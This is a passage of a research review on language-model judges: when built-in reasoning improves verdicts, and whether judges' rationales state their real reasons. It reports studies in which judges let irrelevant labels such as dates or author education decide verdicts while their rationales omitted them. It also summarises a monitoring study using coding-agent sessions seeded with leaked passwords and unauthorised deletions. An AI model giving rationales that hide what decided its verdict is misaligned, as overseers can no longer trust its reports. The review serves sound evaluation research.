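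The labelled examples matter because how often a judge calls a tie depends on the prompt's wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash called ties in 12.4% of judgments with one prompt and 37.6% with a slightly different one. The new method consistently beat majority voting and other standard ways of combining the votes on translation and RewardBench 2, but it needs those human labels and several rounds of thinking for every verdict.

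## Which tasks and which judges gain from reasoning

Reasoning takes time and money and can narrow the spread of a judge's scores, so it is worth using only where it improves the verdicts. Researchers have tested whether it does by switching a model's built-in thinking on and off, by asking for a visible rationale or forbidding one, and by comparing a model trained to reason with an ordinary model of similar size.

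### Tasks that need checking

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with their built-in thinking on and off. The judges chose the better of two answers on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Thinking gave the largest gains for the extra computation in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made the judges less accurate.

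| Judge | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Tokens, compared with no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |

The judges without thinking still wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so the gains of 4.5 to 8.3 points are what thinking adds to a brief visible rationale. A comparison with no reasoning at all might have given different results.

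Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found three patterns. Thinking helps when the verdict depends on checking steps. In one mathematics item, the judge had to know how many factors of 7 there are in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is eight, because each of the seven multiples of 7 contributes one and 49 contributes a second. Assistant B undercounted the contribution of 49. Without thinking, the judge chose B because B's explanations were more detailed. With thinking, it worked out the total itself and chose A.

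A judge doesn't need to reason when the right choice is obvious. For example, when one answer said that Mars looks red because of iron oxide and the other said copper oxide, the judge caught the mistake both with and without reasoning.

Thinking can also hurt when it brings in irrelevant considerations. In the paper's example, a medical question had several options, one of which concerned the right tuning fork for testing a patient's sense of vibration. With thinking on, the judge treated this as the user's main question and marked down the better answer for choosing another option. With thinking off, it chose the better answer, but possibly by chance, since it did so partly because that answer was more detailed. The same preference for detail had led it to the wrong choice in the mathematics item. The paper prints only one example of each pattern, so the accuracy figures for the different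 subjects are stronger evidence.

Even in mathematics, the benefit of reasoning depends on the judge's task. *Rethinking LLM Judges* tested five models on grading solutions to competition problems and compared their grades with human ones. Reasoning freely often made the models' grades less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades. Reasoning within a set structure avoided this loss of consistency and often produced better agreement than grading without reasoning. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, benefited most from the structure.

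A judge that reasons freely may focus on different things in each run, such as a missing justification in one and the final answer in another. This would increase the variance that comes from differences between rationales, and a fixed structure would reduce it.

The most dependable method in the study was to have the judge compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. It was among the three best methods for all five models and the best for three of them. Debates between models and other multi-step procedures did worse than simpler prompts.

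### What clear criteria and reference answers replace

The GPT-4o experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues helps explain why a reference answer can matter more than reasoning. Besides the two prompts compared earlier, they tested prompts with only score descriptions or only a reference answer. The figures are correlations with human scores, averaged over five scores for each answer.

| What the prompt includes | Score only | Feedback, then score | Change |
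|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | +0.065 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 | +0.021 |
| Score descriptions only | 0.641 | 0.638 | −0.003 |
| Both | 0.664 | 0.666 | +0.002 |

Writing feedback did not raise the correlation once the judge had descriptions of what each score meant. When the judge gave only a score, adding the descriptions and a reference answer raised the correlation by 0.242, nearly four times the largest gain from feedback. A developer who finds that reasoning greatly improves a judge should check whether the prompt lacks information such as score descriptions or a reference answer.

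Feedback can still make the scores more repeatable. On another benchmark, which includes answers with deliberate biases, Yamauchi and colleagues removed the reference answer but kept the score descriptions. Agreement between repeated scores (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.647 without feedback and 0.869 with it. They did not report correlations with human scores for that benchmark, so it is unclear whether the more repeatable scores were also more accurate.

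Results on legal questions are similar. For *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese, ranging from recalling a statute to drafting an indictment. A model or a set of rules scored the answers against criteria written by legal annotators, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which human reviewers agreed with the automatic preference. They then ran five judges with and without thinking.

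| Judge | Without thinking | With thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% | 77.8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 75.7% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1% | 74.9% | +1.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually helps. It helped four of the five judges, but the effects are small, and with 1,331 pairs the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about one point. The results also show no clear pattern across kinds of legal task. On writing tasks, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered Qwen3-14B's by 3.6, but there were only 124 pairs.

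Giving the judge a reference answer helped much more than thinking did. It raised accuracy by 2.8 to 8.3 points across five judges, and took Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge, from 86.9% to 91.8%. Thinking had produced little of this gain, probably because a judge can't reason its way to a statute or precedent it doesn't know. Most of the answers also gave their legal analysis before the conclusion, because the researchers had rewritten the queries to ask for it, so the judge already had some reasoning to examine.

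### Summaries and translations

Mathematics, code and law often have answers that a judge can check. Judging the quality of a summary or translation depends more on taste, and models trained to reason have often done worse at it than ordinary models. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) compared each reasoning model with an ordinary counterpart, using the same prompts for both. For summaries, they used SummEval and measured Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 when two rankings put every pair in opposite orders to 1 when they put every pair in the same order. For translations, they used the Pearson correlation with human scores.

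| Reasoning model and ordinary counterpart | Summaries, average tau | English to German, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351 and 0.399 | 0.364 and 0.490 |
| R1 Llama 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315 and 0.375 | 0.421 and 0.590 |
| R1 Qwen 32B and Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355 and 0.393 | 0.388 and 0.521 |
| R1 Llama 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 and 0.228 | 0.310 and 0.476 |
| o3-mini at high effort and GPT-4o-mini | 0.337 and 0.346 | 0.577 and 0.410 |

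The three middle rows show distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. In all four DeepSeek comparisons, the reasoning model matched human judgments less well than its ordinary counterpart. The reasoning text may not be the cause, because the paired models also differ in their training. R1's training rewarded solving problems with checkable answers, which may have made it a worse judge of prose. A narrower spread of scores, which Wang, Zhang and Choi found after a rationale, could also have contributed, because a judge can't rank two summaries that it scores equally.

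DeepSeek-R1 beat V3 only on consistency, which is whether the facts in the summary match the article. Its tau was 0.565 against V3's 0.331. It did worse on coherence, relevance and fluency. Of these qualities, consistency most requires checking one claim after another, so this result fits the pattern in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. The reasoning model also did better on consistency in the Qwen pair, but it did worse in the other three pairs. For example, o3-mini reached only 0.242, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.430.

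OpenAI's o3-mini allows a cleaner test, because the user can set the same model's reasoning effort. On summaries, the average tau was 0.335 at low effort, 0.333 at medium and 0.337 at high. On English-to-German translations, the correlation rose from 0.471 to 0.517 and then to 0.577, and on Chinese-to-English translations from 0.491 to 0.568. The prompts probably explain some of the difference between the two tasks. The summary prompt asked for a score on each quality, while the translation prompt told the judge to find individual errors and rate the severity of each. Further thinking can turn up errors that a first reading missed.

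### Small judges and frontier judges

If thinking makes up for what a judge can't do immediately, weak judges should gain more from it than strong ones. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, showing every pair of answers in both orders. RewardBench's Chat Hard section contains pairs with subtle differences, and its Reasoning section contains mathematics and code. Each cell gives accuracy without thinking and then with it.

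| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 51.9 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 67.6 → 77.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

The average gain was about ten points at every model size, so within this range the weakest judge didn't gain the most. But the tasks that produced the gain varied with size. Thinking helped the smallest model greatly with ordinary chat but hardly at all with Chat Hard, where its accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. The largest model had little room to improve on ordinary chat but gained almost 19 points on Chat Hard. Thinking seems to help most with cases that are too hard for a judge to decide immediately but still within its ability.

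Jayarao and colleagues also counted the cases that the judge got right only with thinking or only without it. On Chat Hard, it was right only with thinking in 22.5% of cases and only without thinking in 4.0%. The figures were 16.6% and 1.7% in mathematics and code, and 6.2% and 2.7% in safety. So thinking corrected many verdicts and made a few wrong, but in safety it made almost one wrong for every two it corrected.

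Safety was also the subject in which a written rubric gave higher accuracy than thinking. The rubric, which defined a correct refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests, raised the 4B model's accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking. For the 1.7B model, the figures were 84.5% and 71.7%. The rubric didn't help the 0.6B model, which scored 44.0%, perhaps because the model couldn't apply the criteria. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for the different parts of RewardBench, so these gains may be larger than a general rubric would give.

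Thinking also helped in other languages. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, it raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 75.57% to 84.45%, with improvements in all 23 languages. The test covered only the 4B model and a random fifth of the items. The gain again varied by category, from 20.3 points for mathematics and code to 10.9 for Chat Hard, 4.4 for safety and none for ordinary chat.

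Thinking also made the 4B model's verdicts more consistent under irrelevant changes. Its verdict stayed the same 91.3% of the time when the researchers swapped the two answers, up from 83.4% without thinking, and 83.5% of the time when they padded the worse answer with extra words, up from 73.9%.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test consisting entirely of such consistency checks. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. One score is the share of pairs that get conflicting verdicts in the two orders. Another is the number of verdicts that would have to change to form a consistent ranking. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all come from one model.

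As noted in the discussion of prompt order, removing the explanation reduced consistency most for weaker judges on SAGE's hard set. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would score almost perfectly on SAGE and could still be wrong half the time. Across 13 judges in the same study, the share of conflicting verdicts had a correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2 questions. This correlation makes SAGE useful for comparing judges, but it is weaker evidence that making one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

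On SAGE's hard set, a later version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, contradicted itself on 39.6% of pairs, compared with 46.7% for a later version of V3. R1's advantage in consistency was greatest in mathematics, where it contradicted itself on 27.6% of pairs and V3 on 49.0%. In safety the two were almost equal. However, Larionov and colleagues had found the original R1 less accurate than V3 on summaries.

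Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high also made it more consistent, though the researchers describe the overall effect of deeper reasoning as minor. Consistency improved more when the judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16.1%. The researchers argue that without fixed criteria, a judge changes its standards from one pair to the next.

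The best evidence on the strongest judges comes from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo, an AI safety organisation, inserted failures such as leaked passwords or unauthorised deletions into records of real programming sessions with AI agents. Sixteen judges rated 2,904 of these records for severity from 1 to 10, once with thinking off and once with it set high.

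Small judges clearly benefited from thinking. Their Spearman correlation with the reference scores rose by 0.06 to 0.09, from, for example, 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most frontier judges showed no clear change. Claude Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012, and its average error fell by 0.12 points on the ten-point scale. GPT-5.5's average error fell by 0.05 points, with no clear change in how it ranked the records. Apollo couldn't turn thinking off completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its figures for those two may understate the effect.

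Apollo Research suggests that its output format had already provided most of the benefit of reasoning. Every judge had to write a detailed, structured rationale and typically gave its first score 60% to 80% of the way through the reply, so the judges reasoned before scoring even with thinking off. Apollo also found that judges with longer rationales were no more accurate, and takes this as a sign that structure matters more than length. But it compared different models, so the result doesn't show what would happen if one judge wrote more or less. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that asked only for the score would directly test whether the format provided the benefit.

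The reference scores might also explain the lack of a gain. They came from a procedure using several models, which matched Apollo's own view in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand but probably has some biases. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any judge's correlation with the reference scores. If the best judges already agree with the reference about as well as its errors allow, thinking can improve their measured agreement only slightly. The small gain for Claude Opus 4.7 on legal questions suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since the reference answers there showed that the model could still improve.

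### Paying for reasoning only where it helps

Estimates of how much computation thinking adds depend on what researchers count. Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens that the judge generated and found that Qwen3-4B generated about six times as many with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues counted all the computation, including reading the question and answers, and found that the same model used only 1.8 times as much with thinking. In Jayarao's tests, thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and took 8.2 times the computation of the plain prompt. Combining several runs without thinking raised it by less than a point and took three times the computation.

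A developer can save money by using thinking only for some verdicts. *Reasoning Is Not Free* treats this as an optimisation problem. For a case z, let p₁(z) and p₀(z) be the judge's chances of being right with and without thinking, and let c₁(z) and c₀(z) be the costs. The aim is to make as many verdicts as possible correct while keeping the average cost within a budget. Leaving aside the refinements, the best rule is to think whenever

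p₁(z) − p₀(z) > λ (c₁(z) − c₀(z))

where λ is a price that rises as the budget gets tighter. Suppose that a verdict without thinking costs 1 unit, thinking costs 5 more, and λ is 0.02. Thinking then has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than 10 percentage points. A mathematics item on which it raises the chance from 60% to 90% qualifies, and a simple factual item on which it raises it from 96% to 97% does not.

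The developer doesn't know these chances in advance, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide from the question and the two answers whether the judge should think. They also wanted it to handle cases unlike its training data, because the computation that thinking requires varies widely. For Qwen3-4B, thinking took 3.4 times as much computation as a plain verdict on one dataset and 11.2 times as much on another. During training, their method can give extra weight to cases that the judge got wrong and to cases that required a lot of computation.

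One test paired Llama-3.1-8B with a version of it that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Alone, the ordinary model was right 67.3% of the time, and the reasoning model 79.9%, at 4.1 times the cost. Choosing between them case by case gave 80.4% accuracy at 2.5 times the cost. Selective reasoning can be more accurate than constant reasoning because the ordinary model is sometimes right when the reasoning model is wrong.

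Asking the Qwen3 judges whether they needed to think saved almost no computation compared with thinking every time, because they answered yes in more than 99% of cases.

With frontier judges, money may be better spent on averaging the scores of different models than on more reasoning. Apollo Research found that averaging brought larger gains than high thinking, which added about $0.10 to the price of each GPT-5.5 verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92. All three together cost $0.89 per record, against $0.42 for Opus alone. Apollo chose the best combinations using the same data on which it measured them, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. For tight budgets, it recommends Gemini 3 Flash with high thinking, at $0.04 per record.

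### Training judges to reason

Training can also teach a judge how to reason about a particular task, but human raters usually record only a score. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, therefore tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind human ratings of stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies. A reasoning model rated each text 16 times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the researchers kept the first attempt whose score matched the human one. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to produce that reasoning followed by the score.

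Training with reasoning raised the model's Kendall's tau with human ratings from 0.197 to 0.281, averaged over eight rating tasks. Training on the scores alone lowered it slightly, to 0.191. But when the model rated how engaging a story was, training with reasoning lowered tau from 0.275 to 0.048.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is essential to the gain, but their comparison also changed other things. They trained the judges with reasoning on one task at a time, and the judge without reasoning on all the tasks together. The starting model also already reasoned before answering, so training it to give only a score may have disrupted an ability it already had.

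The improvement also does not show that the reconstructed reasoning resembles what people thought. Requiring the reasoning to reach the human score filters out very little bad reasoning, because a model guessing at random on a five-point scale would match that score at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time.

The same reasoning proved useful without any training. The researchers had a model extract clearer instructions and more specific descriptions of each score from it, then gave these to four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The four models' average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361. As in the GPT-4o experiment, better criteria produced some of the improvement that one might otherwise expect from reasoning.

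Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which a judge writes its reasoning and a verdict and is rewarded when the verdict is right. The results for two such judges are mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared JudgeLRM with the models it was trained from. On SAGE's hard set, the version with seven billion parameters contradicted itself on 64.3% of pairs, compared with 81.5% for its starting model, but the version with three billion did worse than its starting model, at 75.7% compared with 68.7%. The study attributes this to biases in the training data, which it suggests a smaller model is more likely to pick up. On the legal benchmark of Huang and colleagues, another such judge, RM-R1, scored 68.2%, compared with 65.8% for the general model of the same size and family. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no special training as a judge, scored 76.6% without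 thinking. None of these comparisons tests the trained judge without its reasoning, so they can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the rest of the training.

### The results side by side

| Study | Judge | Task | Kind of reasoning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *Reasoning Is Not Free* | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Choosing between two answers | Built-in thinking added to a short explanation | Accuracy up 4.5 to 8.3 points; best value in mathematics and coding |
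| *Rethinking LLM Judges* | Five models | Marking competition mathematics | Free-form or structured chain-of-thought | No significant change in agreement from free-form; often better with structure |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Scoring open-ended answers | Written feedback before the score | Correlation up 0.065 without score descriptions or a reference answer, 0.002 with both |
| Huang and colleagues | Five models, from Qwen3-4B to Claude Opus 4.7 | Choosing between legal answers | Built-in thinking | Accuracy between 0.9 points lower and 1.7 higher |
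| Larionov and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, its distilled versions and o3-mini | Scoring summaries and translations | Reasoning models against ordinary ones | Mostly worse for the DeepSeek family; mixed for o3-mini |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | RewardBench | Built-in thinking | Accuracy up about 10 points at each size |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Multilingual RewardBench | Built-in thinking | Accuracy up from 75.57% to 84.45% |
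| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | gpt-oss-120b | Comparing six answers to each question | Higher reasoning effort | More consistent |
| Apollo Research | Sixteen models | Rating failures by coding agents | Built-in thinking added to a structured rationale | Correlation up 0.06 to 0.09 for small judges; almost unchanged for frontier judges |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters | Rating stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies | Training on reconstructed reasoning | Tau up from 0.197 to 0.281; 0.191 when trained on scores alone |

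## Whether the rationale states the judge's real reasons

A judge can reach the right verdict and still give a misleading account of how it got there. A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, correct if its claims about the outputs are true, and faithful if it states what actually produced the verdict. A rationale can be plausible and correct without being faithful. The bookshop rationale was plausible but incorrect, because its sum was wrong.

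*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why these properties need separate tests. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. An expert preferred response B, mainly because response A used hashtags, broke the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3's reasons included the missing name and the excess length. o3-mini praised B's emojis, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters, but it didn't check the length of either response.

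Wang, Liu and colleagues measure the share of the expert's reasons that a model also gives. In one comparison, o3 scored 75% and o3-mini scored zero, while the best of 19 models averaged about 40% overall. The measure can identify poor reasons, but it can't show whether they were the model's real ones. If the emojis and the heading did sway o3-mini, its rationale was faithful even though its judging was careless. And o3 may have favoured B for some other reason before it listed its good ones. Researchers can't settle either case by reading the rationales, so they change something in the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

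### How a cue test works

The usual experiment changes one cue and nothing else. Suppose a judge whose verdicts don't vary from run to run compares two stories, with notes that date the first to 2025 and the second to 1950, and picks the first. If it picks the second after the experimenter swaps the notes, the notes determined its verdict, and a faithful rationale would mention the dates. The method comes from work on chain-of-thought by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who put hints about the answer into a model's prompt and checked whether its reasoning mentioned them.

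*Faithful or Fabricated?* calls a judge cue-invariant if cues have no effect on its verdicts. With x for the texts and instructions, c for the cue and v for the verdict, this means that

p(v|x,c) = p(v|x)

for every cue in the test. The rationale should also stay the same in whatever respects the researchers measure. Cue invariance is easier to test than faithfulness, but a judge can have it and still give false reasons. For example, a judge might ignore every author label, prefer the longer text for its length, and then praise its insight.

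### Labels that moved verdicts but rarely appeared in rationales

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from a Reddit forum, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, the researchers added invented labels giving each text's source or date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The judge had to pick the better text and give a brief reason. Then the researchers swapped the labels.

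The table shows the results for stories. The first figure in each cell is the shift, in percentage points, towards the label named in the column. The second is the percentage of all rationales that mentioned the labels.

| Judge | New over old | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
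| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

The shift is a net figure, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than the table shows. If a judge followed the "new" label on 40 pairs and the "old" label on 10, its shift would be 30, even though the swap had changed 50 verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku moved 71 points towards the stories marked as new and never mentioned a date.

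The author's age also mattered on stories, where Qwen3 moved 20 points and Claude 29 towards the text by the older author, but no judge's rationale mentioned age. On ELI5, the label "expert" moved GPT-4o by 18 points relative to an unknown source, compared with 7 for a plain "human" label, and again no rationale mentioned the label. Gender labels had no consistent effect, with shifts between −6 and 4 points, so leaving gender out of the rationales counts in the judges' favour on this test.

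Some judges mentioned the labels much more often on ELI5. Qwen3 mentioned the authors' education in 76% of its rationales and the dates in 57%, while Gemma mentioned them in 58% and 46%. The other four judges mentioned education in 7% or less and never mentioned dates. Marioriyad and colleagues treat all the labels as irrelevant, but a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that can't check every fact has some reason to trust an educated author more. Qwen3 and Gemma may have mentioned the labels because they could pass as good reasons on ELI5. Even if a label is relevant, a rationale that omits it is incomplete if the label decided the verdict.

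The experiment tested only one kind of rationale. The judge had to give its choice first and then a brief reason, which left little room to list every influence. A judge that reasons first might mention the labels more often. The six models also date from 2024 and 2025. With 100 pairs per dataset, shifts of a few points could be due to chance.

### Labels on nearly equal summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* removes most differences in quality between the two texts. One language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and five open judges with seven to nine billion parameters compared them. Two people who checked 100 of the study's pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under several conditions:

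- With no labels, the judge saw only the texts.
- With "true" labels, summary 1 carried the label of a language model and summary 2 that of a traditional summarising program. The second label was in fact false for these pairs, because a language model had written both.
- With flipped labels, the two labels changed places.
- With placebo labels, the summaries carried official-looking badges that said nothing about quality.
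- In the reveal condition, the judge gave a verdict with flipped labels, then saw the "true" ones and could revise it.

The baseline prompt required a verdict followed by a short explanation. Proof-Before-Preference, described earlier, made the judge write and lock its evidence before scoring. The first four columns of figures below show how often the baseline judge picked summary 1. The last two columns show how often a judge changed its verdict after the reveal.

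| Judge | No labels | "True" | Flipped | Placebo | Changed, baseline | Changed, evidence locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% | 15% |

The paper concludes that the baseline followed the "true" labels strongly. The counts don't support its other conclusion, that the baseline hardly followed the flipped labels. With flipped labels, a judge that favours language models should have moved to summary 2. All five moved to summary 1 instead, three of them exactly as far as with "true" labels. The paper's measure records this large movement as almost zero because it counts only movement towards the label that the researchers expected to win.

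The presence of labels clearly changed the verdicts, but their content made much less difference. Swapping the labels changed how often Gemma picked summary 1 by 20 points and Llama by 10, and had no net effect on the other three models. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because in another of the paper's analyses, which used two independent summaries from one model, flipped labels moved the baseline 21 to 25 points towards summary 2.

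Simple label-following doesn't explain the changes after the reveal either. Mistral and Zephyr picked summary 1 every time, whether the labels were flipped or "true". If they had been following the labels, the reveal would have given them no reason to change their verdicts, yet they changed 76% and 82% of them. Perhaps small models tend to change their answer whenever someone asks again. To test this, the researchers would need to ask for a second verdict without changing the labels.

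With locked evidence, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts, a large improvement that comes mostly from ties. Under flipped labels, these judges called 82% to 92% of the pairs ties, whereas the baseline never did, even though its prompt allowed ties. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, so we can infer little from this result about whether locked evidence protects a verdict when one output is better.

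The researchers also made two changes to the texts, padding a summary with redundant wording in one case and making its tone more confident in the other. They compared the baseline and Proof-Before-Preference with a third prompt that told the judge to go through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.

| Prompt | Shift to the wordier summary | Rationales echoing the wordiness | Shift to the more confident summary | Rationales echoing the confidence |
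|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 to 11 points | 30–55% | 4 to 11 points | 48–67% |
| Criterion by criterion | 9 to 14 points | 48–70% | 8 to 14 points | 50–70% |
| Evidence locked | 0 to 2 points | 15–26% | 0 to 2 points | 18–26% |

Going through the criteria made the judges easier to influence than the baseline did. The paper suggests that a confident tone earned extra credit under criteria such as fluency. Padding may also have passed for completeness. Whether reasoning caused the effect is less certain, because the printed prompt asks for the verdict first and then two to four sentences of explanation. The judge may never have written out most of its criterion-by-criterion reasoning.

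The paper reports no confidence intervals. It covers only summaries, so it can't show whether its ranking of prompts would hold for code or advice. Its measures of the rationales are also hard to interpret. When labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same, the reported distance between the old and new explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, any value above 0.5 means the two texts are closer to opposite than to unrelated, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The verdict figures deserve more weight because they are simple counts.

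### What a missing cue proves

A rationale that leaves out a cue might be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this objection to cue tests in general. They gave three small models questions with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning didn't mention the hint, and a cue test would count all of that reasoning as unfaithful.

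They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had influenced it without naming the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning did affect the answer and was only incomplete, as any short account of a complicated process must be.

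This defence doesn't cover the rationales in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. The judge wrote those after its verdict, so replacing them with dots could not have changed it. Even when the reasoning comes first, a rationale that doesn't mention that a label decided the verdict leaves out what the reader most needed to know.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts would do about as well, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89, and a user normally sees only one rationale. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer.

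Mentioning a cue in a rationale doesn't prove that the cue affected the verdict. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved their choices by only −3 and 0 points, respectively. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measured how often two chat models acknowledged biasing material in mathematics problems, warns that a high rate of acknowledgment doesn't show that the written reasoning drove the answer. The rate at which rationales mention a cue is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much the cue changed the verdicts.

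### True reasons that leave the verdict open

A rationale can contain only true statements and still omit what decided the verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers to the question of how to get to a campus are judged on four criteria. Answer A meets two of them by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. Answer B meets the other two by recommending one way and staying within 12 words. If A's two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin. A rationale that correctly lists these merits can support either verdict, unless it also explains which criteria count for more.

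Pan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 pairs with conflicts of this kind, presenting each pair in both orders. Without instructions on how to weigh the criteria, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases. It had assessed every criterion correctly in 153 of these, but in 119 of the 176 it gave no reason for giving one side's merits more weight.

The model accounted for its verdicts more often in ordinary comparisons of answers, explaining the trade-off in 29 of the 36 cases in which it reported a conflict and still chose a winner. The artificial pairs came from simple tasks such as arithmetic and gave the model few reasons to choose from, so the figure of 119 may overstate the problem in everyday use. Pan and colleagues show that the stated reasons were not enough to produce the verdict, so something else must have affected it, but they don't claim to know what happened inside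 the model.

Six smaller judges received the result on each criterion, with instructions to withhold a verdict if any criteria conflicted and not to count criteria as votes. On 577 occasions, a judge nevertheless picked the same winner in both orders, and every time the winner had met more of the criteria. The judges behaved as if they were counting criteria as votes.

Language models that explain official decisions can also leave out real reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing with too many assets and a suitable home of its own, either of which rules it out. A model correctly explains that the assets exceed the limit but doesn't mention the home, so the family could reduce its assets, apply again and receive another refusal. Of 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one real reason, 37% left out something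 that the applicant would also have had to change. Model judges asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations. A judge's rationale may likewise name one real fault in an output but omit another that would have made it lose anyway. The comparison is limited because a judge's preferences cannot be listed in full, as housing rules can.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

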